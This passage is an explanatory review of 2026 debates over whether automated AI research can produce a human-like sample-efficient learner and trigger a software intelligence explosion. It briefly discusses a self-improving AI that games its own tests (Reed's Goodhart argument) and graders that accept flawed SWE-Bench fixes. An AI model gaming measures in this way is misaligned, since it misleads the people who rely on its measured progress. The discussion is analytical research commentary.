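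RL had contributed earlier, when the developers trained these models to reason and write code. None of these studies ran the same loop with the model from before RL, so the size of that contribution is unknown. GPT-4 could run the DiscoPOP loop in 2024, before the first reasoning models, so the basic method doesn't require heavy RL training on problems with checkable answers. Such training may still be necessary for the long series of experiments in TasteVal, where o1, the first reasoning model, had an efficiency of only 0.07.

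Where the ideas came from doesn't matter to someone who just wants a better algorithm, but it does matter for the argument from evolution, because natural selection produced fast learners without any existing research. A language model that combines published methods shows that human knowledge can make the search far shorter, but it gives little evidence about whether a slow learner could have found those methods by itself.

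Developers could use RL more directly by rewarding the language model for each good algorithm and updating its parameters, so that it became better at designing them. But each attempt would require fully training other agents. At 20 million steps per rule, as in the search by Sygkounas and colleagues, a GRPO group of 16 attempts would take 320 million steps. A thousand such groups would take 320 billion steps, more than nine times as many as the search for Disco57 took.

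## 2026: the dispute over whether data-hungry AI can invent a data-efficient learner

The language models that design learning algorithms need an enormous amount of training data themselves. AI companies hope that such models will eventually design a learner that needs no more data than a person does. In 2026 several writers argued about whether this could work and how far models are from human data efficiency.

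Dwarkesh Patel described the gap in June in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in some 200 million by adulthood, whereas frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the person's total, and 200 trillion is a million times. (Patel counts a word as one token, which makes little difference at this scale.)

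Patel doubts that models have become much better at learning from each example in recent years, and thinks they have improved mainly because companies supply more and better data. These companies pay lawyers, consultants and specialists in formatting Word documents to produce examples and marking schemes. Patel counts RL as another source of data, because it uses computation to find good solutions that the model then learns to reproduce.

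An experiment on pretraining partly supports this. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with different combinations of public datasets and training recipes from 2019 to 2025. Newer data reduced the computation needed for a given score 12-fold, and newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. However, small models may benefit more than large ones from carefully chosen data. Better recipes may also have helped mainly by making much larger training runs possible, which an experiment on small models can't measure.

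### What evolution could have stored

One objection is that evolution did for people what pretraining does for a model. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. It has about three billion base pairs, each with four possibilities, so it can store two bits per pair, or 0.75 gigabytes in all. (Patel gives three gigabytes, apparently counting a byte for each pair.) A frontier model takes up terabytes. The brain has about 100 trillion connections between neurons, so the genome could supply only 0.00006 bits for each one, and their strengths must come almost entirely from growth and learning.

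This rules out inheriting the equivalent of a pretrained network, but not inheriting a prior. The genome could still specify the brain's general plan, its learning rules, and innate rewards such as hunger and curiosity. Patel suggests that evolution found good settings and goals of this kind. EMPA, the agent that started with a simple language for describing games, showed that a compact prior can reduce the experience needed by a factor of a thousand.

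The size of the genome also suggests that the instructions for a better learner can be fairly short, which is mildly encouraging. But short instructions can be hard to find, as with the correct sequence in the chain of 20 choices, which takes only 20 bits to write down.

Patel adds that evolution can't explain why models still need so much training to learn new skills after pretraining. An educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language, but a pretrained model seems to need something like that. Patel gives no measurements for this claim, which applies only to skills that developers train into a model's parameters. A model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading the manual once, and the best models learn the games in ARC-AGI-3 in about as few actions as people. The clearest remaining gap is learning that lasts after the session ends.

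### Blind and deaf people

Another objection is that words are a tiny part of what a child takes in. Patel accepts that sight, sound and touch might raise the total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. If a child gets 100 billion and a model gets 100 trillion, the gap is a factor of 1,000.

How a child's data compares with a model's depends heavily on the unit. By one estimate, the senses gather about a billion bits per second, or roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ bits over the waking hours of childhood. A model trained on a hundred trillion tokens, at 16 bits each, gets 1.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, so the child gets 250 times as much data. But most of the child's bits are redundant, since what a person sees usually changes little from one moment to the next.

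Patel replies that blind and deaf people miss much of this input and are still as generally intelligent as anyone else. Steven Byrnes makes the same point, estimating from memory that more than 99% of sensory data is visual. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern Branwen agrees that the amount of sensory data can't explain human intelligence, but notes that deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks, though their ability to solve unfamiliar problems is often normal.

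This is a good argument against counting raw bits. It is weaker against the idea that children learn efficiently because they can act on the world, since a blind child still handles objects, moves around and asks questions. Gwern doubts that idea too, because children often watch the same video hundreds of times and seem to explore new games largely at random. Patel also says deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. That seems doubtful for a child in a signing family, because signers convey ideas about as fast as speakers do.

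### Would a brain-sized model need less data?

Larger models learn more from each token, so the brain's size might explain its sample efficiency. Patel estimates that a frontier model has about five trillion parameters. If one synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is 20 times larger.

A formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, along with a language model called Chinchilla, gives an idea of how much this would help:

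L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the model's loss, or its average error in predicting the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from many training runs. Limited parameters add A/Nᵅ to the loss, and limited data adds B/Dᵝ.

The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. For a given amount of computation, the loss is lowest when making N 1% larger and D 1% smaller would leave it unchanged. This happens when

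α × A/Nᵅ = β × B/Dᵝ

At that point, the parameter term is β/α times as large as the data term. With unlimited parameters, the parameter term would disappear. The data term could then grow by a factor of 1 + β/α before the loss returned to its old level, so the model could manage with less data by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The table gives the result for the original constants and for those Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024, when they corrected the original analysis. The last column is for a model trained on 100 times more tokens than the formula recommends for its size.

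| Constants from | α | β | Data saved with 20 times the parameters | Data saved with unlimited parameters | The same, for an overtrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 4.5 times | 8.5 times | 140 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 4.1 times | 7.1 times | 180 times |

Patel says that unlimited parameters would reduce the data a model needs by a factor of about ten, and concludes that size can't close a gap of thousands or millions. But this figure assumes the best split of computation between size and data. According to Patel and Han, companies train frontier models on up to 100 times more data than that split requires, because a smaller model costs less to run. A larger model could reach the same loss with far less data, so the saving could be more than a hundredfold. Even then, a gap of a million would shrink only to several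 thousand.

The formula is also limited because it compares models with the same loss. As Gwern points out, even small language models already predict the next token better than people do. People must be learning something from their 200 million words that this loss doesn't measure well. Patel similarly concludes that people are on a different scaling curve.

Gwern proposes getting onto a different curve by changing how large networks learn. Developers would train a network with trillions of parameters on a small, varied dataset, using much larger updates than usual. Gwern expects the network to do badly for most of its training and then settle into a solution that generalises as people do. The formula can't predict whether this would work, because its constants come from ordinary training.

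### The case that better priors and more computation explain the gap

An essay on an online forum argued in June that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons and from sensible business decisions. A teenager who learns to drive in about 30 hours has already spent some 16 years learning how objects move and what people are likely to do. The essay cites the experiment by Dubey and colleagues in which people took over ten times as long to finish a platform game when its familiar cues were hidden. A fair comparison would therefore use a pretrained network, such as a language model, which can pick up a new notation from a single example.

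The essay attributes part of the remaining gap to world models, which agents such as EfficientZero V2 rely on but developers rarely use to train language models. Network size may matter too, especially for self-driving cars. Tesla's onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each, which is thousands of times fewer than the brain's synapses. The Chinchilla formula implies that a network this small needs a great deal of data to compensate for its size.

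Developers also haven't tried very hard to save data, since until recently it was easier to collect more text. Repeating the same text up to four times in training works almost as well as replacing the repeats with new text. Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write new documents related to the ones it had, and got up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times more real text would have brought. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to predict patterns produced by randomly chosen rules on a grid, and it then learned ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster.

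The grid patterns saved both data and computation, but according to the essay, most remedies will probably save data by using more computation, as imagined practice and extra synthetic text do. Byrnes has guessed that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch. The essay's estimate is at least a thousand times higher. The amount of computation needed affects the search as well as the final product, because an outer loop can test far fewer candidate learners if each needs a data centre.

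Byrnes agreed that comparing 30 hours of driving lessons with Waymo's entire training data is unfair, but replied that people still do better in a fair comparison. No known algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years watching videos, reading books and exploring virtual worlds, then learn in 30 hours to drive as well as a person. If one existed, Byrnes argued, somebody would have used it, because that would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

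The essay's author agreed that a few ideas are still missing, especially for training world models that keep learning in new situations, but gave a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. This claim is weaker than the one Byrnes had asked for, since two years is far more than 30 hours. The system would need over a thousand times more memory than Tesla's cars have, so the fact that it doesn't exist isn't strong evidence that it wouldn't work.

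### An efficient learner from inside a data centre

Patel's June essay ended with the AI companies' plan, which is to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. The research organisation Forethought defends this plan in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). It expects AI to improve itself rapidly once it can do AI research as well as people, even if the amount of hardware grows slowly, and calls this a software intelligence explosion.

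Forethought accepts that today's algorithms might need millions of examples of every job. But if automated researchers first find an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person, AI will need only about as many examples as a person does. For each job, a thousand volunteers could record their screens and wear cameras for four months, providing more than 300 years of experience.

The argument depends on a distinction between a trained network and the algorithm that trained it. A network that has learned chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm can learn either game. Engineers developed the transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Evolution shaped human learning for hunting and gathering, but people can also learn string theory. An algorithm that researchers discover on digital tasks should therefore also work on physical ones, unless it is obviously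 specialised.

These examples are all successes, and people designed AlphaZero and the transformer. Results from machine-discovered algorithms have so far been less encouraging. DiscoRL's rule worked on new kinds of games, but a rule found by the same kind of search in simple grid worlds did much worse on Atari, and the released rule lost to DQN on several small tasks. A discovered algorithm can overfit to its training tasks, just as a network can. These results support a narrower version of Forethought's claim, in which transfer depends on how varied the tasks used in the search are.

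Forethought proposes testing during the search whether a learning algorithm transfers to very different tasks. Automated researchers would develop the algorithm on, say, mathematics and programming, then see how quickly it learns something like World of Warcraft or specialised accounting software. They would keep revising it until it transferred well. The algorithm might train a network from scratch, learn within the model's context, or create its own practice data as EfficientZero V2 does. Forethought thinks a combination of these will probably work, but isn't sure that training from scratch will ever match human efficiency.

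### The paradigm tax

Forethought also describes a "paradigm tax" that could slow the search. Today's models are good at working with the transformer because they were trained on millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it. When an AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist, so the AI may be worse at using its own invention than at using the methods it learned from people.

An AI that had a new idea could write a paper for its successor to train on. A human researcher might need little more than that to learn the idea, but a model that learns inefficiently needs to see it in many different contexts, so the AI would also have to write many examples and exercises. This takes computation, and models often learn less from synthetic text than from human writing. Both problems would disappear once AI could learn from a single paper, but that is the ability the researchers are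 looking for, so they would face them until they found it.

Forethought expects the tax to slow progress without preventing it from accelerating. Suppose three successive breakthroughs would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months. If the tax makes each one take 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and progress still speeds up. This assumes the tax stays about the same from one breakthrough to the next. If later methods were so unfamiliar that the tax multiplied the three durations by 1.5, 3 and 6, every breakthrough would take 18 months. Forethought argues that the tax should stay constant because every new method arrives without a library. But later methods may also build on earlier inventions that no person has written about.

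There is some evidence that current models depend on familiar ideas. In TasteVal, the models' solutions contained no new components, although the human experts' solutions didn't either.

Data quality is a related problem. Companies now improve their data by paying experts or by having models rebuild software that people wrote, but neither method can supply examples of work better than any person's. AI would have to create those examples by thinking for longer or setting itself harder problems. Forethought considers this possible because setting a problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. It thinks all these data problems together are unlikely to more than double the length of the software intelligence explosion.

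### The Goodhart Singularity

Four months before Forethought's report, *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argued that this kind of isolated improvement would fail. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed expects an AI that improves itself inside a data centre to keep getting better at its own tests without becoming much more capable outside.

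Reed's first reason is that better sample efficiency can't help when there are no samples. Programmers have published a vast record of the steps of their work, but for most jobs the internet contains only descriptions and advice. It has no equivalent record of people negotiating with an armed group or persuading investors to fund a company. Reed compares training on descriptions and advice to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Anthropic's Claude, for example, can write convincing strategy advice for the board game Dominion but isn't a strong player.

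Simulations might not help either, because the AI has to know whether a simulation is realistic. Reed cites a finding about SWE-Bench, a test in which models repair real software. The software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that an automatic grader accepted. The problem is worse for business and politics, where success depends on preferences that nobody knows until people make their choices, such as what customers will think of a product that doesn't exist yet.

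This is a strong argument that an isolated AI won't master every profession, but Forethought doesn't claim that it will. In Forethought's account, the data centre produces a fast learner, which then learns each job from real examples. Reed anticipated this and asked how researchers could tell which of two learning algorithms was better without a varied set of real problems to try them on. Forethought proposes testing them on very different digital tasks and a few real ones. They therefore disagree mainly about whether success at, say, accounting software and unfamiliar games predicts success at managing a factory. Reed's objection would also be weaker if AI companies stayed in close contact with their customers during the search, as they do now.

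### Sutton: learning has to continue

Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", rejects part of the plan for a different reason. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and Khurram Javed explain why they founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. Sutton finds it strange to expect lasting expertise from language models, which learn new concepts during training but then keep the same parameters however long people use them.

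The argument rests on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent, partly because it contains many other agents. No agent can therefore learn everything about the world in advance, so it has to keep adjusting its approximations to the part it is in. Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake" for the same reason, since any program that generates it describes a much smaller world. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does. Experts would have to work out how to do this before they could produce useful training data, but a drone could discover how by learning from its own flights.

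They accept some simulation, but want the agent to learn its own world model and correct it when predictions fail. Sutton says nobody has yet built an agent that both learns a model and plans with it. That seems too strong, because EfficientZero V2 does both. Javed narrows the claim to models based on concepts the agent has discovered itself, such as a plan to take a flight, rather than on predictions of the next moment.

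The main technical obstacle is that training on a new example can damage what the network already knows. Sutton's remedy begins with a separate step size for every parameter:

wᵢ ← wᵢ − αᵢ gᵢ

Here wᵢ is a parameter, gᵢ is the gradient of the error with respect to it, and αᵢ is its step size. If two parameters have a gradient of 2, but their step sizes are 0.01 and 0.00001, the same example moves one by 0.02 and the other by 0.00002. The agent would learn the step sizes too, so that most of its knowledge stayed nearly fixed while a few parameters adapted quickly. A second algorithm, continual backpropagation, regularly adds new units with random parameters, and ordinary training then determines which are useful.

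Learning the step sizes is a form of meta-learning, but it happens during one continuous stream of experience instead of across separate tasks. Javed says developers couldn't just add it to an existing language model. They would have to train a new one from scratch, so that it learned about the world and how to keep learning at the same time. During that training, a slow learning process would produce a faster one within the same model.

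Sutton thinks the problem of forgetting can be completely solved, and he hopes to demonstrate much better continual learning within a couple of years. So far his approach is a research plan that has not been demonstrated at the scale of a language model. It also addresses a slightly different problem from Patel's. An agent could keep learning throughout its life without learning quickly from each example, although an agent that retains what it learns should need less data for later tasks.

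### Patel changes his forecast

In June, Patel had promised to return to the question of whether AI researchers that learn inefficiently could discover efficient learning. Patel (2026) did so in November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, and was much more optimistic about AI progress. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. Patel now expected it by 2030 at the latest, and possibly as early as 2027.

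The main reason was AI's success in mathematics. Models have solved famous problems by combining ideas from different fields and trying them persistently, though there is little evidence that they can ask deep new questions. Patel thinks that ability matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company can use a training method as soon as an experiment shows it works. Patel also cites Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher who believes people could have invented the transformer two years earlier from ideas already available.

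Current models have a good chance of finding an efficient learner if it is also a new combination of known ideas. If it requires a concept nobody has thought of, their success in mathematics is much weaker evidence that they can find it. The transformer is also an imperfect example, because it let models train on far more data but didn't give them anything like human sample efficiency.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answered Cindy Wu's criticism that choosing a good measure is most of the difficulty. Patel suggested several measures that would apply to any kind of AI, such as how quickly it masters a video game it has never seen, or whether it could work out general relativity after reading only texts from before 1700. Improvements on such measures should be useful elsewhere, because learning algorithms tend to apply widely.

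The video game test shows how hard it is to choose a good target. The best models match people on ARC-AGI-3, yet Patel says in the same discussion that AI remains worse than people at almost everything and can't replace a video editor. A search aimed only at learning turn-based games quickly could succeed without producing the kind of learner Patel wants.

Others expect less from automated research. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In a simplified example, if each improvement leads to another only a fifth as large, an initial gain of 1 adds up to a total of 1.25. Naam admits that forecasters have often underestimated AI, and a breakthrough in sample efficiency could change the loop's strength. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*,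 expects AI to become superhuman at the engineering needed to run experiments, but doubts that this will make models dramatically different in nature.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models on a private collection of code had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. More computation, more data or better algorithms could each lower the loss, so this doesn't show that the models need fewer examples. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027.

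### What experiments could test

Byrnes's claim is the easiest to test. Researchers could give one general algorithm a fixed amount of video, text and simulated experience, then allow it 30 hours to learn a new physical skill. Success would refute the claim, but failure would be harder to interpret because a larger network might have succeeded. Gwern's proposal is also testable. Gwern suggests training multi-trillion-parameter models for relatively few steps and evaluating them on arithmetic and on recognising small images, including examples designed to fool them.

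To test Forethought's claim about transfer, one team could search for an algorithm on digital tasks while another kept a set of very different tasks secret until the search ended. Reed's main worry is that the search would adapt to the final test, and this secrecy would prevent that. If customers or physical machines determined success on some of the secret tasks, the experiment would also show how well success on digital tasks predicts success elsewhere.

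To measure the paradigm tax, researchers could remove all writing about a known method from a model's pretraining data, then count how many explanations and worked examples the model needs to use the method as well as a model trained on the full data. If a single paper were enough, the tax would be small. They could test Sutton's claim about forgetting by comparing two new models, one with learned step sizes and one without, as both learn a long series of tasks.

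Small experiments could give misleading answers to all these questions, because some algorithms help only at a large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a change to the network makes a small training run 1.1 times more efficient and a run with 100,000 times more computation 4 times more efficient. A search that tested only small networks might discard the change. Davidson guesses that this dependence on scale will slow progress only slightly, because companies probably measure their improvements every few months at close to full scale, and asks them to publish the data that would show whether this is true.
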